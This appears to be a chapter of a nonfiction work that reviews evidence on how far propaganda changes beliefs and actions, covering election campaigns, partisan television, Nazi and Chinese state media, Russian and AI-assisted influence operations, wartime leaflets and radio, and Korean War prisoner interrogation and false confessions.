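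A campaign can also gain by changing who votes. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump that ran for eight months in five closely contested states. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout, but turnout seemed to rise by 0.4 percentage points among people likely to favour Biden and fall by 0.3 points among those likely to favour Trump. Together, these small changes could matter in a state won by a fraction of a point.

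Reaching voters may also be getting cheaper. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day.

### Partisan television

A news channel can reach the same people every day for years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used a natural experiment in 9,256 American towns to measure how the arrival of Fox News, a conservative channel, affected voting. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel than in towns that didn't.

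They estimated that Fox had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers who were not already Republicans, depending on how they measured the audience. A review of the evidence in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, gives the effect on the national vote as 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points. In Florida, 0.15 points would have been about 9,000 votes.

Fox's influence appears to have grown. Martin and Yurukoglu (2014), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different natural experiment, based on the channel number each cable company gave Fox. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and the numbers did not seem related to local politics. In the published version, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that 2.5 extra minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched because the number was low.

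They then estimated that without Fox, the Republican share of the national vote would have been about 0.5 points lower in 2000, 3.6 points lower in 2004 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. They attribute the growing effect to a larger audience and more conservative coverage. The later figures are much less certain than the first, because they depend on a model of how viewers choose channels and change their opinions over several years.

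Even regular Fox viewers can change some of their views after watching a rival channel. In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla paid a randomly chosen group of them $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week, and used quizzes to check that they had watched. The viewers learned about subjects that Fox had covered less, such as the long-term effects of COVID-19, and became about seven points more likely to support voting by mail. They also became more likely to agree that if Trump did something wrong, Fox would not report it.

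Most of these effects had disappeared two months after the payments stopped, and the participants had largely gone back to Fox. Their views had looked fixed partly because they kept choosing the same source. Both channels could influence viewers just by choosing which true stories to cover, as the prosecutor influenced the judge by choosing which test to run.

Internet personalities may have a similar influence. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment that encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators for several months around the 2024 election. Those paid to keep up with creators who discussed politics moved towards more liberal positions. Like the CNN experiment, this one paid people for their attention over a long period, whereas most persuaders have to attract attention themselves.

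### Propaganda in Nazi Germany

Hitler's public speeches between 1927 and 1933 made almost no difference to the Nazi vote in most elections, according to *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018). The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. To test part of the common view that Nazi Germany proves propaganda can capture a whole nation, Selb and Munzert compared changes in the Nazi vote in places where Hitler had spoken with changes in similar places nearby where he had not.

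The Nazi vote rose just as steeply in places Hitler never visited, during an economic depression that had discredited the governing parties. This counts against the popular belief that his speeches converted crowds. It does not show that Nazi propaganda as a whole was useless, since people far from a speech could still read about it in a newspaper.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with strong and weak radio signals, which depended partly on hills between the transmitter and the listener. Before 1933, the democratic government controlled political broadcasts and largely kept the Nazis off the air, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio. By the election five weeks later, good reception was helping the Nazis.

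As the dictatorship took hold, radio also helped the party recruit members. Joining the party is weaker evidence of belief than voting for it in a free election, because membership could protect someone's job. Later broadcasts increased attacks on Jews and denunciations of Jews to the authorities most where antisemitism had been strong for generations, and reduced them where it had historically been weak. Some of the people who acted may not have changed their beliefs. They may already have hated Jews and learned, from hearing the government endorse that hatred, that it would not punish them for acting on it.

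Nazi indoctrination had its most lasting effects on children. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans of all ages about Jews. People who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme antisemitic views. Those who had lived through the same years as adults were less antisemitic than those who had been children.

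These children had learned antisemitism at school, in the Hitler Youth and from films and radio, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of each. Prior attitudes also mattered, since the effect was largest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before the First World War, perhaps because parents there repeated what the schools taught. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a state can durably change what people believe, because the effect survived half a century in a country that publicly rejected Nazism.

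### Censorship in China

People who can get round government censorship may still not read foreign news. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free software that opened blocked foreign websites. Nearly half of those given the software never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news.

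The researchers also encouraged some students to try the foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about articles in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The payments stopped after four months, but the students kept reading, unlike the Fox viewers, who returned to their old channel. The students came to know more about events the government censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy, and their new opinions lasted.

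Censorship had therefore worked partly by keeping people from finding out what foreign newspapers offered, which left them little reason to seek those papers out. The students passed on only a little of what they learned to their roommates, and Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people had uncensored access. However, students at universities in the capital are unusual, and people less interested in the wider world might have stopped reading when the money stopped.

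### When sustained propaganda works

Prior sympathy is the best-supported condition for success, since it strengthened the effects of both Nazi radio and Nazi schooling. This also fits Mercier's claim that people mostly accept messages that agree with what they already think. But propaganda that builds on existing prejudice can still do harm. The German schools seem to have turned a common prejudice into an extreme one, and radio led some people to act on theirs.

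Campaigns and broadcasts had more influence in several places where little competed with their message. German radio helped whichever side controlled it, and Hitler's speeches made a difference only when the campaign was one-sided. American campaigns persuade more people on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. Length of exposure also matters, because the effect of a week of advertising fades within days, while a channel can renew its influence every evening.

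The evidence on youth comes mainly from Germany, where children spent years in Nazi schools, heard few other views and could not easily leave. They may have been more impressionable than adults or just more exposed to propaganda. The effects of the other conditions are also hard to separate, because governments that control broadcasting usually control schools and punish dissent as well.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

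A foreign government working in secret has few of these advantages, because its audience has thousands of other sources. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 1,500 American Twitter users who had answered surveys during the campaign. They identified the Russian posts that could have appeared in each person's feed and compared this possible exposure with changes in the person's opinions.

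One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw far more of them than anyone else. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. Seeing more Russian posts was not measurably associated with changes in people's opinions of the candidates, positions on issues or votes.

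The Russian accounts supported Trump and mostly reached people who already intended to vote for him. That left them few votes to win, although they could still have made his supporters more enthusiastic or more hostile to the other side. Eady and colleagues found no sign that exposure to the accounts had made people more polarised.

A study of this size could have missed an effect large enough to decide the election. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a total of about 78,000 votes, or roughly half a percent of the votes in those states. A national survey of 1,500 people cannot detect a change that small. Evidence about the most heavily exposed users is even weaker, because 1% of the sample is only about 15 people. Users also weren't randomly assigned to see the posts, which makes the comparison less reliable.

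The study also covered only Twitter, though the agency was active on Facebook and Instagram too. Separately, Russian military intelligence stole and released emails from the Democratic Party, and American journalists reported on them for months. The emails may have mattered more than the fake accounts, because voters learned of them through news organisations they already followed.

An operation that changes no votes can still do damage if people believe it changed some. Eady and colleagues suggest that the long argument over Russian interference may have made Americans more suspicious of their elections. If so, the operation's main effect came from its reputation, which journalists and politicians did the most to spread.

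### AI-written propaganda

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using OpenAI's language models to rewrite articles from other publications, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the articles written with AI about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

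The site's operators had therefore increased their output without an obvious loss of quality. But a survey experiment could not show how many people would have found DCWeekly on their own, or whether any of them changed their minds after reading it.

OpenAI's reports show the same gap between output and effect. In May 2024 the company said it had stopped five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that were using its models. It rated them on a scale from 1 to 6 that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. A report in June 2025 described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, replies to those posts and performance reviews of its own work. Operators have a reason to tell their superiors that they are succeeding, so such reviews are poor evidence of influence. Low engagement is better evidence that an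 operation failed, but OpenAI can only measure it for the operations it catches.

More direct evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment whose title is its main finding. A small average effect does not rule out occasional successes. In late 2023, DCWeekly published a false story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million with American aid. The story spread widely on social media, and some members of the US Congress repeated it while deciding whether to send Ukraine more money. Congress delayed the aid for months, but many Republicans already opposed it, and nobody has measured whether the story changed any votes.

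## Psychological warfare since 1914 and the evidence that it worked

Armies have dropped billions of leaflets since 1914, but there is little evidence that many of them turned determined enemies against their own side. Leaflets and broadcasts have done more to help people who already wanted to surrender, desert or join a resistance movement. Propagandists and defeated generals have often claimed much greater effects, usually relying on statements from prisoners or the agencies that wrote the messages. Two studies of wartime radio provide firmer evidence.

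### The legend of 1918

During the First World War, British military intelligence distributed almost 26 million leaflets, at first from aeroplanes and later from unmanned balloons that drifted over the German trenches. Some carried postcards from prisoners describing how well the British treated them. Others carried the message that the German soldiers' leaders were using them as cannon fodder.

After Germany lost, its commanders said the leaflets had worked. Paul von Hindenburg, who had led the army, wrote that many thousands of men had unsuspectingly "consumed the poison", and his deputy Erich Ludendorff compared the Germans to a rabbit hypnotised by a snake. The generals had good reason to blame propaganda, because it let them present a military defeat as a trick played on an unbeaten army. By the summer of 1918 their last great offensive had failed, the Allied blockade had left civilians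 hungry, and American troops were arriving in large numbers. German nationalists, including Hitler, built a myth of betrayal on the generals' explanation.

The victors had little reason to object, since British propagandists could take credit for shortening the war and Americans who regretted joining it could say that the British had fooled them. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell wrote the first systematic study of the subject, *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927). He described how governments had tried to stir up hatred of the enemy, keep their allies, win over neutral countries and demoralise the other side. Lasswell considered propaganda one of the most powerful instruments of the modern world, but he mainly studied the messages and the people who produced them, so he could not measure how the messages affected their audience.

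The legend later helped the German army resist propaganda. In a 1948 study reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954), the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz describe how Nazi officers warned soldiers about 1918 and promised victory if they refused to be tricked again. In September 1944, the German commander at the French port of Boulogne told his men that the leaflets falling on them were a sign of weakness, because the Allies desperately needed the port.

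### White, grey and black propaganda

Britain set up a Political Warfare Executive in 1941, and the United States created an Office of War Information the following year. For the invasion of western Europe, the two countries ran a joint Psychological Warfare Division under General Dwight Eisenhower. Paul Linebarger, an American officer who had worked on propaganda in China, drew on the wartime experience for his textbook *Psychological Warfare* (1948), which treated propaganda as a military specialty with its own intelligence, planning and organisation.

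Practitioners sort propaganda by what the audience can tell about its source. White propaganda names its real source, as the BBC's broadcasts to Germany did. Grey propaganda, such as an unsigned leaflet, names no source, and black propaganda names a false one. For example, the British ran a radio station that posed as a German forces station and mixed music and accurate news with damaging rumours. Even a black broadcast that consists entirely of true statements is manipulation, because it deceives listeners about who is speaking and why.

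A propagandist who disguises the source of a message can reach people who would ignore an enemy, but the benefit may not last. Daniel Lerner, who studied the Allied campaign after serving in it, argued that audiences eventually recognise grey and black propaganda and stop believing whoever sent it. He thought people had to believe what a propagandist said before they would do what he asked.

Deceiving a few commanders can be easier than persuading an army. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy landing craft to suggest that the main invasion would come near Calais. Hitler delayed moving forces from there for nearly seven weeks. The Allies had two unusual advantages: they controlled much of what German intelligence could learn, and the Germans already thought Calais was the most likely target. The second advantage fits Mercier's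 account of vigilance, which would predict that people more readily believe a lie that matches their expectations.

### From the Cold War to "cognitive warfare"

During the Cold War, the United States broadcast to communist countries through Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, which the Central Intelligence Agency secretly funded for its first two decades. The Soviet Union planted forged documents and false stories in foreign newspapers. Both sides could count their broadcasts and articles much more easily than they could measure how many people changed their minds.

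The measured effects of foreign broadcasts have sometimes been surprising. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that West German television made East Germans more supportive of their communist government. Viewers seem to have watched mostly for entertainment, which may have made life under the regime easier to bear. Another study cited in the same paper found that American radio increased support for Boris Yeltsin in Russia's 1991 presidential election.

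Academics also benefited from the belief that propaganda was powerful. American military, intelligence and propaganda agencies paid for much of the early research on mass communication, and Schramm explains that his textbook began as training material for the United States Information Agency, which ran the government's foreign propaganda. The research did not always reach the conclusions that propagandists wanted. Shils and Janowitz concluded from their work on the German army that people should give up "erroneous views concerning the omnipotence of propaganda".

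Since the 2010s, military writers in China and NATO countries have adopted the term "cognitive warfare". Definitions vary, but most cover attempts to affect how people think and make decisions as well as what they believe. Analysts have applied the term to disinformation, staged photographs and displays of force in the South China Sea. Research on covert online operations gives little support to the term's implication that an enemy can damage a population's thinking much as it might damage a bridge. Officials who want larger budgets still have a reason to exaggerate both the threat and their own abilities.

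### Testing army films on soldiers

The US Army could test propaganda on its own soldiers far more rigorously than on the enemy. It showed them the film series *Why We Fight*, which explained the causes of the war and what was at stake. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested the films in controlled experiments and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

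According to a Social Science Research Council summary published that year, the films taught soldiers many facts but had a smaller effect on their opinions and little or none on their motivation. The researchers found the same pattern for every film they studied in the series. The army had made sure the men saw the films, and the men clearly understood them, since they learned the facts, but knowing more about the Battle of Britain apparently gave them little extra desire to fight.

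When the researchers tested soldiers again long after one of the films, the men had forgotten many of the facts, but some changes of opinion had lasted and a few had grown. Psychologists call such growth a sleeper effect. One possible explanation is that people at first discount an argument because of its source, then later remember the argument but forget the source. Most of the persuasive effects that Coppock and others measured faded, so a propagandist could not count on lasting ones.

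The psychologists also tested whether a speaker should mention the other side's arguments. Doing so persuaded more of the men who initially opposed the speaker's view, and more of the men with greater intellectual ability, whatever their initial view. It worked worst on less able men who already agreed, and may have weakened their opinion slightly. Enemy soldiers mostly start out opposed, so this result suggests that propaganda aimed at them should admit some bad news. German officers anticipated this tactic and warned their men that the Allies exaggerated their own losses to seem honest and would lie when it mattered.

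### Why German soldiers kept fighting

Shils and Janowitz used interrogations and surveys of prisoners to study why the German army kept fighting when so many of its men expected to lose. They concluded that soldiers fought mainly for the small group they lived with. A man who trusted his comrades, had officers who looked after him and received regular supplies would usually keep fighting, whatever he thought about politics. In September 1944, more than half of 634 prisoners thought Germany was losing or were unsure of the outcome, yet only 5% worried about anything other than personal or family problems.

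Allied leaflets reached these men easily. During most of the campaign in western Europe, between 60% and 80% of prisoners said they had seen one. In Normandy the figure was as high as 90%, but the Germans there had high morale and resisted fiercely.

Most readers also believed what the leaflets said, but few acted on that belief. Of 150 prisoners the Allies captured in October 1944, 65% had seen leaflets, and most of these said they believed them. About 40 explained what they meant. Five said the leaflets had helped them and their comrades surrender. Seven said they had been powerless to act, and eight said that as soldiers and decent people they would never have considered deserting. The other 22 thought events had proved the leaflets right, but implied that this had made little difference to them in battle.

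The prisoners remembered practical promises far better than political arguments:

| Subject of the leaflets | Prisoners who remembered it, late December 1944 | Early February 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Good treatment of prisoners and staying alive by surrendering | 63% | 76% |
| Military news | 15% | 30% |
| The hopelessness of Germany's overall position | 13% | 26% |
| Attacks on German leaders | 7% | 8% |

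These figures cover only prisoners who remembered at least one subject, and remembering a message doesn't mean acting on it. Other evidence also suggests that the political attacks failed. In most monthly surveys between June 1944 and January 1945, more than 60% of prisoners expressed confidence in Hitler. The share fell to about 30% only when the army was breaking up. Of 53 actual and potential deserters in the Mediterranean, just one gave a political reason.

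Appeals to surrender worked much better on groups that were isolated and no longer functioning as units. American teams used loudspeakers to tell such men how bad their position was, arrange a ceasefire and explain how to surrender. One armoured division reported taking more than 500 prisoners this way during a four-day advance to the Rhine. Leaflets for larger surrounded units had less success, because the men were still organised and the Allies could not arrange the necessary ceasefire.

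Shils and Janowitz admitted that the studies they used "left much to be desired" scientifically. The historian Omer Bartov later objected that losses on the Eastern Front destroyed small groups of comrades too quickly for loyalty within them to explain why the army kept fighting. He gave more weight to Nazi beliefs and brutal discipline. If he is right, Allied leaflet writers had an even harder task, since convinced Nazis were the prisoners most likely to insist that no German would believe the leaflets.

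### Surrender passes and defection programmes

The Allied leaflet that best convinced Germans they would be safe as prisoners looked like an official document. It contained a guarantee, signed by Eisenhower, that the holder would have safe passage through Allied lines and the protection of the Geneva Convention. Many German soldiers carried a copy, and in some places they traded Allied leaflets on a black market. When one version left out the signature, soldiers doubted that it was genuine.

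The pass was believable partly because the British and Americans had a reputation for obeying the law and usually did treat prisoners well. Shils and Janowitz thought the pass reduced Germans' fear of capture, which may have made some less willing to fight to the death, but they saw no sign that it made men oppose the war. Other leaflets advised soldiers to hide in cellars until the Allies arrived. This became a popular way to surrender because it spared men the guilt of deserting.

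From 1963 the South Vietnamese government and its American allies ran the Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme, which used leaflets, broadcasts and recorded appeals from defectors to promise communist fighters an amnesty and help in starting a new life. By 1967 officials had counted about 75,000 defectors, but some analysts believed that fewer than a quarter were genuine. Local officials wanted to report success, and people who had never fought could claim the benefits. Even an accurate count would include fighters who left because they were hungry, ill or afraid of bombing, and who might have gone home anyway.

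The American-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi forces during the 1991 Gulf War. In a much-quoted survey of Iraqi prisoners, 98% had seen a leaflet, 88% said they believed it and 70% said it had affected their decision to surrender. These prisoners had also spent more than five weeks under air attack, often with little food or water.

Surveys of this kind leave out everyone who did not surrender. Suppose 80 of every 100 soldiers in an army have seen a leaflet, and 10 of the 100 surrender for reasons unrelated to it. About 8 of those 10 will have seen the leaflet, so a survey would find that it had reached 80% of prisoners, even though it had persuaded nobody. To measure the leaflet's effect, researchers would need to know how many of the soldiers who fought on had seen it.

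Asking prisoners about their reasons does not solve the problem. They depend on their captors for food and safety, so they may say what they think an interviewer wants to hear. Many cannot know what they would have done without the leaflet. The interviewers often work for the organisation that dropped the leaflet.

In September 2022 Ukraine's military intelligence service launched "I Want to Live", a telephone and online service through which Russian soldiers can arrange to surrender. By January 2024 officials said that more than 220 had done so. A count of surrenders is better evidence than a prisoner's opinion of a leaflet, but this figure comes from one side in the war and has no comparison group. Some of these men would probably have surrendered another way, and the total is very small compared with the several hundred thousand Russian soldiers in Ukraine.

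### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in northern Uganda in the late 1980s, was notorious for abducting children and forcing them to fight. Uganda offered its members an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home. Local radio stations began broadcasting appeals from parents who promised to forgive their children, and from former fighters who said they were free and well. One told his old comrades where to surrender and assured them, "There is nothing bad they do to people here."

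A military offensive in 2008 scattered the group across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. The United Nations and aid organisations then helped more stations broadcast such messages. Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, used differences in reception caused by hills to measure the results, as the study of Nazi radio did.

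They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and calculated how much messaging reached each one in each year from 2008 to 2015:

daily messaging in a square = sum, over all stations, of (share of the square covered × hours of messages broadcast a day)

For example, a station that covers half a square and broadcasts an hour of messages a day adds half an hour to that square's daily total. If another station covers the whole square and broadcasts for half an hour, the total is one hour. The researchers then compared changes over time in squares that received different amounts, allowing for distance from the transmitters, the weather and crop prices.

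In the 2018 version of the study, Armand and colleagues reported these effects for a square with full radio coverage:

| | About 20 more minutes of messages a day | More than an hour a day, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the conflict | −3% | −14.7% |
| People returning from the group | +1% | +6.0% |
| Looting by the group | +1.6% | +9.7% |

Small amounts of messaging had almost no effect. Music, news and religious programmes on the same stations made no difference to the conflict, which suggests that the appeals themselves mattered. As a check, the researchers placed imaginary transmitters at random on the map, and these had no apparent effect.

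The increase in looting was unwelcome. The group stole more of most goods, but the rise was largest for food, probably because the group was losing members and struggling to survive. Armand and colleagues also cite research in South Sudan, where the messages made civilians more anxious about being attacked.

*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, puts the total effect at about 1,151 fewer deaths and 297 extra returnees, out of 2,073 people who returned. The 2018 version of the study estimated 520 extra returnees, so the total depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

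These totals also suggest how much surveys can exaggerate a broadcast's effect. By the published estimate, the messages accounted for about 14% of returns. But when Armand and colleagues surveyed former fighters in Congo, 67% said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to leave, as did 89% of returnees surveyed by Invisible Children, an American charity that helped to build the stations. The surveys covered different groups of people, and the answers may have been honest, since a broadcast can influence someone who would have escaped anyway. But treating either survey figure as the share of returns caused by the radio would overestimate its effect several times over.

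### BBC broadcasts to occupied Italy

After Italy abandoned its alliance with Germany in September 1943, German troops occupied the north and centre of the country. Italian partisans fought the Germans and the Italian fascists who supported them. The BBC's Italian service broadcast news and propaganda to the whole population and coded messages to the partisans. A sentence such as "The hen laid an egg" could tell one group when to expect a parachute drop of weapons while meaning nothing to anyone else.

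Gagliarducci and colleagues used sunspots to separate the effect of these broadcasts from everything else happening in the war. The BBC's night-time signals reached Italy by reflecting off an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere, which changes with solar activity. Reception therefore varied from month to month, by different amounts in different towns, for reasons unrelated to the fighting.

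No monthly record exists of partisan activity in each town, so the researchers counted episodes in which German or fascist forces killed people in response to resistance. They studied 5,873 municipalities, mostly during the ten months before liberation, and found an average of about one episode per municipality every 20 months. A signal one standard deviation stronger added about three more over the same period, or about two under an alternative statistical method.

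The effect is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers replaced the real sunspot figures with figures from later years 1,000 times, and the false signals almost never produced an effect as large. A better signal did not measurably increase killings unrelated to resistance, such as those during military retreats. However, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added months when towns were far from the fighting.

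The timing suggests that the BBC mainly helped partisans coordinate. Its effect was greatest around the time the Allies liberated an area, when attacks on the Germans would have been most useful. Good reception in one month raised violence in that month and the next, but reception over the previous two or four months had no additional effect. If the broadcasts had gradually persuaded more Italians to resist, months of good reception should have had a growing effect.

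Two other networks, one broadcasting for the fascists and one for the Allies from liberated cities in the south, mainly carried propaganda and had no observable effect on the violence. Distrust doesn't easily explain the Allied network's failure. When Allied researchers surveyed Sicilians in late 1943, 47% named the Allied station in Palermo as the most credible, compared with 22% for the BBC. But Sicilians were living under Allied occupation, so they may have been reluctant to criticise an Allied station.

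The study does not rule out slower kinds of persuasion. The BBC had been broadcasting to Italians since 1939 and may have won many of them over before the period studied, an effect the researchers could not detect from monthly changes in reception. The historian Lo Biundo writes in *Voices of Occupiers/Liberators* (2015) that the broadcasts raised the morale of civilians living under fascism, which they could have done without leading those civilians to take up arms. Gagliarducci and colleagues looked for a lasting political effect but found no link between good reception during the war and the results of Italy's 1946 election, though they consider this comparison less reliable than their main one.

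The partisans usually attacked and then hid, so German and fascist troops often took revenge on unarmed civilians. Better BBC reception increased killings of civilians by more than it increased killings of partisans.

### Whether such messages only help people who already want to act

A common explanation for these results is that wartime messages rarely make people want to surrender or rebel, but people who already want to can learn from them how to do it safely. Many members of the Lord's Resistance Army had been abducted, so they had an obvious reason to leave, and they learned from the radio about the amnesty and where to go. Italian partisans were already fighting, and the BBC told them where to collect supplies and which areas the Allies were about to bomb. The explanation also accounts for the failure in Normandy, where most German soldiers had read that they could surrender safely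 but did not want to.

However, the fact that someone surrendered does not show that they had wanted to all along. A proper test would measure people's wishes before they heard a message, or send practical instructions to some and emotional appeals to others. The African stations nearly always broadcast both kinds of message together, so Armand and colleagues could not tell which mattered. They think the appeals from parents may have changed how fighters felt about going home, as well as what they knew about it.

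Evidence from Germany suggests that broadcasts can sometimes do more than pass on instructions. Gagliarducci and colleagues cite research showing that Allied bombing made treason by Germans more likely and BBC propaganda tended to strengthen this effect. Germany had no large organised resistance for the BBC to direct, so the broadcasts probably worked by changing what listeners thought of the war or of their chances. Shils and Janowitz similarly believed that months of leaflets about Germany's hopeless position had encouraged defeatism, which made men more likely to surrender once their units had broken up. In both cases, much of the effect came from military force.

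Messages might also work by convincing people that others will join them. A soldier who is alone in refusing to fight risks execution, but he may be safe if his whole company refuses. The BBC told people in occupied countries that others shared their views, and one Allied leaflet urged German soldiers to ask their comrades how they felt. Shils and Janowitz describe the theory behind that leaflet but give no measure of the leaflet's success.

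The African study offers little support for this idea. Most of the extra defections were by one or two people at a time, and the researchers found no sign that one fighter's defection made others more likely to follow. Nearly all the former fighters surveyed had heard comrades discussing the broadcasts, so information clearly spread within the group. Hearing a former comrade on the radio may have mattered mainly because it proved that someone had left and survived.

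## Captivity, fraud and false relationships

A captor decides when prisoners eat, sleep and speak to anyone, and people can come to confide in a patient fraudster or an AI companion more than in anyone else. These relationships allow more control over a person's life than a leaflet or broadcast does, and they can make people say and do things that a message alone would not. Lasting changes in belief are much less common, but the few people who undergo them may lose their savings or lose touch with reality.

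### Brainwashing and the 21 who stayed

The American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, in articles about Chinese communist methods. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his warnings had little impact until American prisoners in the Korean War began confessing to outlandish crimes. By February 1953, Colonel Frank Schwable, whose plane came down in 1952, and other prisoners had falsely confessed to germ warfare. About 5,000 of the 7,200 American prisoners signed confessions or petitioned their government to end the war, and 21 refused to go home when the fighting stopped.

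The 21 alarmed the American public, but about 4,400 prisoners went home, so only about one survivor in 200 stayed. Those who stayed had mixed motives. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and feared punishment, while Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, wanted to escape racial discrimination. The fear of punishment was realistic, since the US Army court-martialled and imprisoned two corporals, Claude Batchelor and Edward Dickenson, who had refused to return but then changed their minds. According to the photo caption *Former POWs go to school in Beijing*, 23 Americans had at first refused, and the armistice terms gave them 90 days in a neutral compound to reconsider.

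Far more Chinese and North Korean prisoners refused to return home. Rare Historical Photos' *Twenty-one American soldiers refused to return to America* puts their number at 47,000. American officials presented those refusals as free decisions, although both communist and anti-communist gangs had pressured prisoners in the camps.

### How captors obtained cooperation

Most communist interrogation methods came from older police practice. Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, two doctors who studied these methods for the US government in the 1950s, found no secret drug or scientific technique behind prisoners' confessions. The evidence that interrogators adapted Ivan Pavlov's experiments on conditioning dogs, as many people assumed, is very doubtful. Soviet interrogators concentrated on extracting confessions, while the Chinese put more effort into re-educating prisoners in groups.

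An isolated prisoner had no one to contradict his captors or reassure him that he was right. Hunger, cold and lack of sleep made it harder to think and made any relief more valuable. He also depended on his captors for food, medicine and letters from home, and sometimes the interrogator was the only person he could talk to, so an occasional cigarette or kind word mattered a great deal. The sociologist Albert Biderman, who interviewed returning airmen for the US Air Force, thought that making a man stand for hours often worked better than beating him, because the pain seemed to come from his own body, so he felt he was fighting himself.

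Biderman summarised these methods in a chart to explain how the Chinese had obtained *false* confessions. In 2002 American military trainers at Guantánamo Bay used the chart in a class for interrogators.

The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, drew attention to the small concessions they had made. According to Global Dashboard, a blog on international affairs, captors got a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to share it in a discussion group or a radio broadcast. Each step was easy to justify after the one before. Schein wrote that "only a few men were able to avoid collaboration altogether," because most did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese.

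Small concessions can influence free people too. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road safety sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks before. Most later experiments have found much smaller effects.

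*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) examines American civilians in Chinese prisons, where the pressure was more intense. Cellmates further along in their own "reform" criticised a newcomer for hours a day, and their own treatment depended on his progress. In Schein's account, captors first undermined the prisoner's confidence in his old view of himself. The prisoner then looked for a new outlook that would end the pressure, and the people around him rewarded him for keeping to it. Schein asked readers to treat many of the book's claims as hypotheses, and he had too few prisoners to test them.

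### Compliance and lasting belief

A prisoner may sign a petition to get medicine without believing what it says. An army study of returning soldiers classed about 15% as active collaborators and 5% as determined resisters. The other 80% mostly did what they had to and avoided attention. Schein concluded that the Chinese had obtained a great deal of cooperation but converted very few prisoners.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reached a similar view after interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through what the communists called thought reform. Some Westerners came out badly confused, and a few sounded like converts. But Lifton judged that the programme had failed to win over the Westerners as a group to communism.

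Nobody followed the returning soldiers' opinions long enough to say exactly how many kept communist views. If the 21 who stayed were the only converts, the rate was about 0.5%. It would be higher if some men went home privately convinced, and lower if some of the 21 stayed only out of fear. Nearly all of the 21 eventually left China, but this does not show that they had given up communism.

Release probably mattered because it ended the conditions that supported the new views. Former prisoners could again talk to people who disagreed with their captors, and they had old convictions to return to. Germans who grew up under the Nazis often had no earlier convictions and no one to argue against Nazi views during their schooling, which may help explain why their antisemitism lasted for decades.

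### Confessions that suspects come to believe

In 1973 Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old in Connecticut, came home and found his mother dying. Police questioned him for many hours, told him he had failed a lie detector test and suggested he had blocked out the memory of killing her. Reilly came to believe he must have done it, and signed a confession. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, but the case collapsed when evidence emerged that he had been miles away.

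Reilly trusted the police and believed that the machine could detect guilt, so he understandably saw the test result as strong evidence. Isolation and exhaustion made it harder for him to question either assumption.

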